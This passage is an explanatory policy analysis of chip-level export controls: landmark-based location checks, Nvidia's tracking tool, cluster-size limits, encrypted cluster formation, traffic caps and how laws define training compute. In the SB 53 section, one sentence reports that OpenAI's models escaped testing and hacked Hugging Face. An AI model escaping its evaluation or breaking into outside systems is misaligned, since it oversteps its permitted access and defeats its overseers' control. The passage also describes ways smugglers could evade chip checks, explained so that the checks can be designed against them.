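
1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer, checks the signature, and calculates how far away the chip could be.

The signal has to travel both ways, and nothing travels faster than light. Therefore:

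```
distance <= signal speed × round-trip time / 2
```

Light covers 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that answers in that time is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would reduce the limit to about 1,000 km. The smaller limit holds only if the signal went through ordinary fiber. An owner using a chain of radio links could put the chip farther away and still answer in time, so a regulator who wants certainty should use the speed of light.

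Any time the chip spends signing counts as travel time, so one millisecond of signing adds 150 km to the limit. The landmark could subtract a typical signing time, but then an attacker who found a faster way to sign could make a chip look closer than it is.

The owner can't predict the random number, so they can't send the answer early, and holding it back only makes the chip look farther away. Delay is therefore hard to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, prefers delay to GPS for this reason, although GPS is much more precise.

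However, all of this depends on the chip's key staying secret. An attacker who extracted the key could put it in a small computer beside the landmark, and that computer would answer promptly while the chip ran in another country. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by measurable traits of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their proof of concept re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

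Using several landmarks narrows the area. Suppose two landmarks are 1,500 km apart, one due east of the other, and measurements from each show that the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Either measurement alone places the chip within a circle of about 3.1 million square kilometers. Together, they place it where the circles overlap, a lens 500 km wide and about 1,300 km long, with an area of roughly 450,000 square kilometers. A third landmark to the north or south could shorten the lens.

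Published accuracy figures are much better than this. Voltgrid News cites a figure of about 20 miles at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Center for AI Safety's CAIS Action Fund gives about 50 miles. To prove that a chip is within 20 miles (32 km), a landmark would need to receive the chip's reply in about 0.2 milliseconds, so it would have to be very close to the chip.

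Analysts can make a good estimate of a chip's location from slower answers if they learn how long signals usually take between known places. But an owner can distort this estimate by delaying the answers to some landmarks and not others. The upper limit on distance still holds when answers are delayed, so it is the better basis for a rule that people have a reason to evade.

### "Inside" rules and "outside" rules

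A fast answer proves that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow answer proves almost nothing about the chip's location. If the rule is "not in China" and the landmark is in Beijing, a chip that takes 100 milliseconds to answer might be in Europe, or it might be across the street from the landmark, with its owner delaying every answer by 99 milliseconds.

A landmark in Singapore would be more useful. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is more than 1,900 km away. A chip that responds within 12 milliseconds is at most 1,800 km from Singapore, so it cannot be on Hainan or in mainland China.

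Anyone writing a location rule for a chip therefore has to replace "not in country X" with "within an approved area". This area consists of circles around landmarks, and no circle may overlap X. The rule in the Chip Security Act is instead based on whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country, and pings can settle that only by showing that the chip is somewhere else.

A chip that doesn't respond fails the check under an inside rule, even if it is sitting legally in a warehouse, but it doesn't violate an outside rule. The Act's optional reporting requirement works like an inside rule because it applies when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. It also allows reasonable time to repair the mechanism, which an inside rule needs.

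Geography determines how much harder the inside version is to satisfy. Santiago, Chile, is more than 16,000 km from any part of China. If China were the only forbidden destination, one landmark in Santiago could cover most of South America with a limit of 100 milliseconds. Forbidding a country closer to Santiago would shrink the area that landmark could cover, so adding countries to the list could require new delay limits or more landmarks. According to AI Frontiers, fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

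### Borders and slow networks

Near a border, it matters that signals travel more slowly through fiber than at the full speed of light. A reply over perfectly straight fiber takes 50 percent longer than one at light speed, so the distance limit calculated from a chip's response time is 1.5 times its true distance. A landmark 90 km from a border can therefore confirm that a chip is on the same side only if the chip is within 60 km. If signing and network equipment add 0.1 milliseconds, that range falls to 50 km.

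Verifying a chip's location is harder still when its data center is 20 km from a border. Even with a landmark next door, the chip's signed response would have to arrive within about 0.13 milliseconds, and signing alone could take longer than that. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a memo that shares its title with the IAPS paper and is based partly on interviews with seven academics, proposes placing landmarks more densely near borders. In-person inspection may be the only way to verify the sites closest to a border.

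According to the memo, weak networks can also send traffic on long detours. A chip and a landmark might be in cities 100 km apart that exchange traffic through a hub 1,000 km away. The signal would then travel about 4,000 km round trip, taking 20 milliseconds in fiber, and that delay would establish only that the chip was within 3,000 km of the landmark. Ordinary congestion is less of a problem because it can only add delay, so the landmark can repeat the test and use the fastest response.

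The test is useless beyond a certain delay. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so an answer that takes longer than 133 milliseconds could have come from anywhere on Earth. A link through a geostationary satellite takes more than 470 milliseconds, so the test cannot locate a chip that relies on one. Some data centers have no outside connection, and the CAIS Action Fund argues that the Act's audit option would cover these.

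Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which machines confirm that they are still together, without establishing where they are. After a single visit by an inspector, this check could reveal that someone had removed a few machines, but it would not detect a smuggler moving the whole group.

### The rule on the chip

If the landmark only reports the chip's location, the chip signs random numbers and needs no location rule. If the chip must enforce the limit, it can time the landmark's replies instead. In this sketch, every approved circle lies entirely within the permitted area, so one successful check is enough to show that the chip is inside it.

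```
at regular intervals:
    choose a landmark i from the stored list
    send it a new random number N and start a timer
    when a reply arrives, stop the timer
    if the reply is N signed with LANDMARK_KEY[i]
       and the time taken <= DELAY_LIMIT[i]:
        LAST_SUCCESS := the clock

while the chip is on:
    if the clock - LAST_SUCCESS <= MAX_AGE:
        run normally
    otherwise:
        follow FALLBACK (slow down or stop)
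```

Each landmark takes 68 bytes, 64 for its public key and 4 for its delay limit. The chip also needs 8 bytes for the time of its last success, 4 for the longest permitted gap between successes, and 1 for the fallback. The total is 217 bytes with three landmarks and about 34 kilobytes with 500, though a chip would rarely need more than the few nearest to it.

People draw the circles and convert them into delay limits beforehand, so the chip never has to store a map or work out which country it is in. If two circles each extend beyond the permitted area but their overlap lies inside it, the chip can require responses from both landmarks in the same round. The chip then also needs a stored list of landmark pairs and a little more fixed code.

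This rule barely counts as a bounded-memory rule, because the chip has to store only its last success. The landmark could instead do the timing itself and sign a license that expires a week later. The chip would then need only the license check described earlier, which is a fixed-parameter rule and does not refer to location.

Having the landmark measure the delay also keeps the timer where the chip's owner can't tamper with it. If the chip did the timing, an owner who slowed its timer to half speed would halve every delay it measured, and the chip could pass the location check from twice as far away.

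The permitted gap involves the same trade-off as the length of a license. With a gap of one week, a smuggled chip could run in a forbidden country for up to a week.

### Reporting a location or refusing to run

The same measurement can lead to a report or a shutdown, and errors do far more harm when they lead to a shutdown. Suppose 100,000 compliant chips each pass their daily check 99.9 percent of the time, so that 100 fail on an average day. If the chips only report, someone repeats the test and perhaps makes a few phone calls. If they must pass every day to keep running, 100 chips stop, and each may interrupt a job that uses thousands of others. Failures would also come in groups, since a cut cable could disconnect a whole data center.

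Commerce could use location data to decide whom to investigate, even if it never required geofencing (disabling chips outside a permitted area). IAPS noted that governments could later lock or slow chips that fail the location check. This would be a small technical step because the check would already exist. Buyers who fear an off-switch therefore have some reason to worry about a check that only reports location.

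If chips refuse to run without a recent successful location check, whoever operates the landmarks can stop them by turning the landmarks off or answering slowly, which is the same power a licensing authority has. If chips only report the result, a dishonest operator can still report a false failure to get an owner investigated, or falsely confirm the location of a smuggled chip. The operator also sees which chips are online and when. Requiring landmarks run by different operators to agree would limit false reports, but it would give each operator more power to block a successful check.

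Landmarks also need protection, because every distance is measured from a landmark's known position. Someone who secretly moved a landmark, or copied its key to a server in a forbidden country, could make nearby chips look compliant.

Supporters of the Act expect the chip companies, not the government, to hold the location data. The CAIS Action Fund describes a system in which agencies get no live feed and companies notify the authorities only when they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the June text allows Commerce to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and to require companies to supply that information. How private the data stays would depend on how Commerce used those powers.

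### What CSET found

CSET's 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the fullest comparison of ways to track AI chips. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about it in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The report covers physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. The geolocation methods include GPS, pings, and a technique that infers a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

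They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. They recommended that BIS initially accept any method that meets the criteria. The Act would also allow a company to state that it still has its chips, but such a statement is not among the methods that met all four criteria.

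The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Inspections never detected more per dollar than pings. Because this result held across so many sets of assumptions, it probably doesn't depend on a particular estimate of prices or smuggling rates. Feldgoise nevertheless told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations, and he recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

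He also expected only modest results from location checks. He thought they would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but that no one could know how much smuggling they would deter.

Other estimates put the cost of landmarks low. IAPS calculated in 2024 that a system could be set up and run for several years for less than $1 million. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* estimates 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest figure is small compared with the trade that landmarks would help police. AI Frontiers recounts one case in which smugglers sent about 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia.

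### Nvidia's software and the argument over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

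By then Nvidia had built its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses data from servers and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

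Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. Voltgrid News notes that the company has not said when the new requirement starts or what happens to operators that refuse. The tool's signed reports work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Auditors of older chips, such as the H100, would apparently have to rely on unsigned data, which an owner could falsify. Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that the tool helps detect smuggling but that no company can stop it alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

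Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible in general. Transformer also describes a demonstration on an H100, and IAPS concluded that software alone could check location on existing chips. The objection that these checks are untested is stronger. Nobody has run such a system worldwide against smugglers with a strong financial reason to defeat it, and a tool's use by honest customers is little evidence of how well it would withstand smugglers.

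Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but the Act does not require it, since a daily or weekly check would satisfy its ping option. The article's stronger objection is that a GPU at the same location in Singapore could be serving a US company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Pings cannot show who is using the chip, however many landmarks there are.

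Foster wants to go further than the Act. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. If those licenses depended on location, a failed check could keep a chip from working.

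## Limits on how many chips may work together

A chip can pass every location check while a foreign company rents it and thousands of others over the internet to train a model. BIS had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company could therefore rent chips abroad that nobody could ship to it without a license. BIS narrowed this gap on November 19, 2026, with a rule based on how much computing power a data center supplies to certain foreign companies.

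### The November 2026 threshold

The new section of the export regulations, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, requires a license to export or transfer advanced AI chips when the sender knows they will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), "significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, at one data center or across "linked data centers". The firm describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

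The threshold also applies after the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which sets out the rule, says that a data center's owner or operator may need a license if the center later starts supplying that much computing power to the listed companies. Data centers already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one. The total can change whenever a customer rents more chips or an operator connects two sites, so a single check at export would miss many violations.

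The rule requires companies to investigate their customers and apply for licenses. To enforce the same threshold, a chip would need to determine which customers the rule covers, which chips belong to the same cluster, and how much total computing power those chips have. Signed credentials could identify the customers. The other two tasks concern the network and the chips on it, which a guarantee processor can at least partly observe.

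### From TPP to chips

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so 333 of them, or roughly 42 eight-chip servers, come to just under the threshold.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much computing power a company can use at one time, not how much it uses in total. A company could rent 700 H100s for ten years without exceeding the threshold, but would exceed it by renting 7,000 for a day. At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s would take more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The threshold would keep a company from training a very large model at one site in a practical amount of time, but would still allow it to train smaller models.

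A chip enforcing this limit should add up TPP instead of counting chips. A 760-chip limit based on the H100 would allow more than 27 million TPP if the owner switched to B200s. Adding up TPP also works for clusters that mix chip models. For example, 400 H100s and 150 B200s total 11,720,000 TPP, and another server with eight B200s would bring the total to 12,008,000, which is over the limit. Each chip only has to store its own TPP, a four-byte number that the manufacturer can set permanently.

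It also matters whether the total covers each listed customer separately or all of them together. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to supplying "an entity" in one passage and "companies" in another. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same data center, each has less than 5 million TPP, but together they have more than 14 million. Separate totals would require each chip to record which customer it serves, while a combined total would require only a mark on every chip that serves any listed customer. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for companies to raise.

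### A fixed set of partners

The simplest on-chip limit on cluster size predates the rule. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024), a working paper from the research organization RAND, proposed a "fixed set", in which each chip can communicate at full speed only with a preset group of other chips. The idea is that a government could allow the export of powerful chips if buyers couldn't combine them into a supercomputer.

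The check can be very short:

```
for each connection to another device D:
    if D proves that it holds a key in PARTNERS:
        allow full speed
    otherwise:
        allow at most OUTSIDE_RATE
```

If each public key takes 64 bytes, a chip in a group of 256 needs about 16 kilobytes to store the keys of its 255 partners, and a chip in a group of 760 needs about 49 kilobytes. All members could instead share a single 32-byte secret key, but an attacker who extracted it from one chip could admit any number of outsiders to the group. The manufacturer could also give each chip a signed certificate with a group number. Each chip would store the manufacturer's public key and its own group number, and the size of the group would depend on how many certificates the manufacturer issued.

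All three are fixed-parameter rules. The chip doesn't have to add up any TPP, because someone did that when choosing the group.

Limiting the number of partners per chip doesn't limit the size of the cluster. If each chip could choose any two partners, an owner could connect 10,000 chips in a ring. Every chip would obey the limit, but data could still travel from any chip to any other. Each chip must therefore belong to only one group, and every chip in a group needs the same list of members.

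A permanent list causes problems when chips fail. If 5 percent of a group of 256 fail each year, about 220 will be left after three years. The owner can't replace the failed chips with chips from another group, and a buyer of used chips would have to buy a whole group to get full performance. This may deter smugglers, who would get less for a few stray chips, but it also penalizes honest owners for ordinary breakdowns. An authority could sign a new list whenever a chip needed replacing. The chip would still make the same comparison, but the list would need rollback protection, as firmware does.

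### Encrypted cluster formation

Petrie and Aarne propose a more adaptable scheme for flexHEG, called encrypted cluster formation. The owner decides which chips work together, and the chips' guarantee processors set up encrypted links that only those chips can use. The group can change from one job to the next.

The process starts with a network graph, which is a list of devices and the connections between them. In the version with central approval, it would go roughly as follows:

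1. The owner submits the graph to an approving authority.
2. The authority looks up each device's public key in a register of genuine devices, checks that the cluster is within the limit, and signs the graph together with the keys.
3. Each guarantee processor checks the signature and finds its own place in the graph.
4. Each pair of connected devices uses the public keys to confirm each other's identity and agree on a session key, a temporary secret key for that link.
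5. The guarantee processors encrypt the traffic on each link with its session key and reject anything that they can't decrypt.

The authority counts the chips, so each chip has to do little more than check the license and search for names on a list. An expiry date in the signed graph would require the owner to get a new approval.

The decentralized version has no approving authority, so the devices have to do its work:

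1. The owner sends the proposed graph to every device on it.
2. Each device looks up the others' public keys and checks that the manufacturer has certified them.
3. The devices confirm that they have all received the same graph, for example by exchanging signed fingerprints of it. (A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does.)
4. Each device adds up the TPP of all the devices on the graph and refuses to continue if the total exceeds the limit.
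5. Connected devices agree on session keys and start encrypting, as in the central version.

The third step prevents an owner from giving different graphs to different chips. Without it, an owner could give chips 1 to 700 a graph of one cluster and chips 700 to 1,399 a graph of another. Chip 700 would be in both clusters and could pass data between them. Each device must also reject a second graph while it belongs to the first, which it can do by storing the fingerprint of its current graph.

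A list of 760 H100s takes about 15 kilobytes, with 16 bytes for each device's identity and 4 for its TPP, so the decentralized version needs little memory. It is a shared-record rule because it needs records from other devices. The owner does not have to disclose a cluster's layout to an authority or wait for permission to rearrange it. But every device must contain correct code for reaching agreement with hundreds of others, and a rival state would want to audit that code.

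### What encryption costs

Encrypting a link takes work in proportion to the data that crosses it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's direct links to other chips, which can carry 900 gigabytes per second, would take about 3 percent of the chip's computing power. They estimate that encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory, which can reach 3,350 gigabytes per second, would take about 11 percent.

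They also give a figure of 0.5 percent for PCIe, the connection between the chip and the rest of its server. The printed formula would give 11 percent again, because it repeats the figure for memory traffic. PCIe on an H100 carries up to 128 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, about one twenty-sixth of the memory traffic, so the answer should be about 0.4 percent, though the error makes no practical difference.

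A limit on cluster size requires encryption only on the connections that leave the enclosure. If the enclosure protects the memory as well as the chip, the overhead is roughly 3.4 percent. Separate encryption circuits could encrypt these connections without slowing the AI chip, but they would need some extra silicon and power. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would typically tolerate a cost increase of 1 or 2 percent, rising to 5 percent if regulations required it and 20 percent with strong top-level support. By that standard, developers would accept encrypted links if a government required them but might find them too expensive to adopt voluntarily.

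These percentages don't include delay. Chips in a training run often wait for each other's results, so encryption that adds a little time to every message could slow the run by more than the percentages imply. Petrie and Aarne therefore require the design to have a minimal effect on both the delay and the capacity of the links.

### Adding up linked data centers

Operators already sell clusters that span more than one site. In October 2026, the data center company WhiteFibre launched a service that joins two facilities 83 km apart over 12 strands of leased optical fiber and presents them to customers as one cluster, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026). Nvidia advertises networking equipment that it says can make data centers hundreds of kilometers apart function as a single unit. Operators could easily avoid a limit that applied to each building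 separately, which explains why the November rule includes linked data centers.

A chip cannot apply the legal definition directly. The definition Morrison Foerster describes depends on what the facilities do together, such as balancing workloads and replicating data. These activities describe how a business operates, but a guarantee processor has access only to encrypted packets and their destinations. Counting any connection as a link would be too broad, because almost every data center is connected to the internet, and most of the world's AI chips would then belong to one cluster.

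An on-chip rule could use connection speed as a substitute, counting two groups of chips as linked if the connection between them can carry data faster than a stored limit. This determines which chips to include in the total, though the resulting network won't always match the one defined by law.

Even then, a facility can't find the total by adding its immediate neighbors' chips to its own. Suppose facilities A, B, C and D each supply 250 H100s to a listed company, and fast links connect A to B, B to C, and C to D. B and C would each count 750 chips, or about 11.9 million TPP, while A and D would each count 500 chips. All four would conclude that they are within the limit, but together they have 1,000 chips and 15.8 million TPP.

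To find the true total, the facilities have to pass on records about one another. The records must identify individual chips, or some chips would be counted twice when the network contains a loop. If A, B and C all connect to each other, C receives A's records from A and again from B. Merging the records by chip identity removes the duplicates.

In the sketch below, each chip stores a list of all the chips in its linked network, and the check runs before a new link opens.

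```
before opening a fast link between networks X and Y:
    lock X and Y against other changes
    exchange signed lists of devices and their TPP
    MERGED := every device on either list, counted once
    if the sum of TPP over MERGED <= LIMIT:
        every device in X and Y stores MERGED
        open the link
    otherwise:
        keep the link closed
    unlock X and Y
```

The lock is necessary because two changes that are each acceptable may not be acceptable together. If X, Y and Z each contain 300 H100s, X can link to either Y or Z and stay within the limit. If X started both links at once, each check would count 600 chips, but the resulting network would have 900 and exceed the limit.

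Chips that leave the network are harder to handle than chips that join. When a chip stops responding, the others can't detect whether it has broken down or is still working over a connection they can't observe. If the network removed it from the list at once, an owner could hide chips by unplugging a cable. The network could instead keep counting a chip until its session keys expire, after which it can no longer communicate at full speed.

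The limit keeps the memory requirement small. Chips reject any link that would exceed it, so they never need to store a list much longer than the largest permitted network. If LIMIT is 12,000,000 and the rule ignores chips with a TPP below 1,000, no list can have more than 12,000 entries, or about 240 kilobytes. The difficult parts are exchanging trustworthy records and agreeing on changes.

An authority could avoid all this by deciding itself which facilities count as linked, adding up their TPP, and signing a list for the chips to follow, as in the centrally approved form of cluster formation. The on-chip part would then be a fixed-parameter rule again. The authority could also examine contracts and network maps and apply the legal definition as written. However, it would have to learn about every change to the network, and operators that rearrange their clusters daily would object to needing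 approval each time. It may work better for the authority to sign the outer boundary and let the chips form any smaller clusters within it.

Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves listed companies from the rest. This separation would also suit an on-chip rule. An operator with 10,000 chips could assign 700 H100s to listed customers and give those chips their own signed list, and the count would not need to include the other 9,300.

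### Capping the traffic that leaves a group

Encryption keeps outsiders off a group's fast links, but the group still has to communicate with ordinary computers to receive users' questions and load data from storage. Two groups could use the same connections to exchange training results, with an ordinary computer relaying the data. Any limit on group size therefore needs a second limit, on the rate at which data leaves the group. The OUTSIDE_RATE in the fixed-set check is one such limit.

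A rate limit is easy to express as a bounded-memory rule with one counter. The chip counts the bytes it has sent in the current second, blocks further traffic when the count reaches the limit, and resets the count to zero when the next second begins.

The limit has to apply to the whole group. If each of 256 chips may send 1 gigabyte per second, the group can send 256 gigabytes per second, more than enough to join it to another group. The designer can divide the group's allowance equally, giving each chip 1/256 of it, so the chips don't have to coordinate. But the chip that handles most of the communication with users will use up its share while the rest of the allowance goes unused. Letting chips transfer unused allowance to each other would fix this, but would require a shared record instead of a simple counter.

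The right number depends on how much data the groups would need to exchange. Suppose two groups are training one model with 100 billion weights, and each group sends 200 gigabytes (two bytes per weight) every time they combine their results. Suppose also that a training step takes 10 seconds and that work stops during each exchange. The table shows the share of time the groups would lose if they combined results after every step or every 500 steps.

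| Group's outgoing limit | Time to send 200 GB | Time lost, exchange every step | Time lost, exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB per second | 2 seconds | 17% | 0.04% |
| 1 GB per second | 200 seconds | 95% | 4% |
| 2 MB per second | 28 hours | 99.99% | 95% |

A limit of 1 gigabyte per second on communication between groups of chips makes joint training almost pointless if the groups have to exchange results after every step. If they need to exchange results only every 500 steps, the same limit wastes only 4 percent of their time, and it would have to be 500 times lower to be as restrictive as before.

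### Training over slow links

Researchers have been reducing how often the parts of a training run need to communicate. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2023) trained language models on eight separate groups of chips and matched the results of ordinary training with 500 times less communication. Their models had at most 400 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used a related method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents.

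INTELLECT-1 took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. These results don't establish how much efficiency a developer would lose in a much larger run, and even a modest loss is expensive when a run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But they do show that a regulator can't derive a safe limit from how developers train models inside one data center, where communication is fast and there is little reason to reduce it. Some newer kinds of training may need even less communication between groups of chips, because much of the work is generating a model's attempts at tasks, which each group can do independently.

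A regulator could respond by setting the limit very low, but that would affect ordinary users. At 2 megabytes per second, a group of chips could send text to 5,000 people at once at 400 bytes per second each, but only four video streams at 500 kilobytes per second each. If the same limit applied to incoming data, loading the 100-billion-weight model from storage would take 28 hours.

Some exceptions would make a low limit more tolerable. Incoming traffic could have a higher limit, since two groups that train a model together must both send results and would still be restricted by the outgoing limit. A group has to save its progress regularly in case of a breakdown, and those files can be as large as the model. The chips could encrypt these files with a key that only the same group holds and leave them out of the count, because no other group could use them. But each exception adds code, and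 an error in deciding which traffic is exempt could defeat the limit.

The number would also need revision as training methods improve. The November threshold has less of this problem because an official can treat two facilities as linked based on evidence of how they share work, even if the connection between them is slow. An on-chip limit that counts only fast links would treat them as separate.

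## Caps on training compute

A cap on training compute restricts the total number of FLOP used to train a model, no matter how many chips share the work or how long they take, whereas a limit on cluster size restricts how fast a developer can train it. Developers can estimate the total FLOP before they start training, but nobody can reliably predict what an untrained model will be able to do.

### Thresholds in law and in draft treaties

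*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals, four of which would cap the compute of a training run, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed the lowest of these caps. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organization that wants to halt progress toward AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their draft has three thresholds:

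- It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- It bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training means further training after a model's main run, and the draft also applies the term to any training of a model that predates the treaty.
- It requires advance approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² FLOP.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) kept all three numbers. The cap is below the training compute of some well-known models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP). MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the cap would cost about a million dollars. The cap is deliberately low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

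Existing laws use training-compute thresholds to trigger duties for developers, not to cap training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission and take steps to reduce the risks. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers may exceed either threshold, so a chip would only have to help verify which models had crossed it. The cap in MIRI's draft would need to be enforced, but the draft relies mainly on inspectors at the data center and treats on-chip mechanisms as something to develop later.

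Both laws are in force. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, after OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

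The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that a 2026 amendment delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but not its rules for general-purpose models.

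### What counts as training

All three texts count the main training run, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at a task). They differ on which other training-related work they count.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) go into the most detail. For models that may pose systemic risk, the general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, because a developer may be unable to distinguish that data from other public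 data.

The definition in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the law, covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". It does not mention synthetic data or failed experiments. MIRI's draft defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, chiefly its weights.

| Type of work | MIRI's draft | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
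|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Outside the definition of a training run | Counts, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Abandoned runs | Count if they belong to one large search for the best training settings; otherwise each is a separate run | Don't count if people merely learn from them | Not mentioned |
| Testing a model's abilities | Outside the definition | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

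Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the main run, 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on private synthetic data, and 4 × 10²⁵ on failed experiments. The total is 1.5 × 10²⁶. The EU method gives 1.1 × 10²⁶. California's method gives 9.5 × 10²⁵ if the synthetic data doesn't count, which puts the model just below the state's threshold.

The texts also treat number formats differently. Chips can calculate with 32-bit, 16-bit, 8-bit or shorter numbers, and the shorter formats are faster but less precise. The EU guidelines count every operation equally. MIRI's draft uses the higher of the total number of operations and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations. An earlier draft, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), defines FLOP as 32-bit operations only.

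A run with 6 × 10²³ operations in 32-bit format and 3 × 10²³ in 16-bit format totals 9 × 10²³ under the EU rule. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, MIRI's total is 1.5 × 10²⁴, which is over its cap. The 2023 definition doesn't count the 16-bit operations, so it gives 6 × 10²³, and it would give zero for a run that used only 16-bit numbers. A chip can handle any of these rules by counting each format's operations separately and multiplying each count by a stored weight.

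EU developers do not need exact counts. They can use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. One that the Commission describes is:

```
compute = number of chips × time × top speed × share of top speed achieved
```

The Commission applied this formula to a model that took 370,000 H100 hours to train. It assumed that the chips ran at 50 percent of their top speed and got about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 35 percent, it would have got about 4.6 × 10²³. A counter on each chip would replace that assumption with a measurement.

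### Why one counter per chip is not enough

As with metered licenses, a counter on each chip records how much work the chip has done but not which model the work was for. A chip that did its share of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run can show the same count as one that worked on a thousand unrelated small models.

A model's development can also span many months and several owners. One company might train a model in spring, improve it on another cluster in fall, and release the weights for others to modify. Under the EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The chips used for the modification can measure their own compute, but calculating that fraction also requires a record from the chips that trained the original model.

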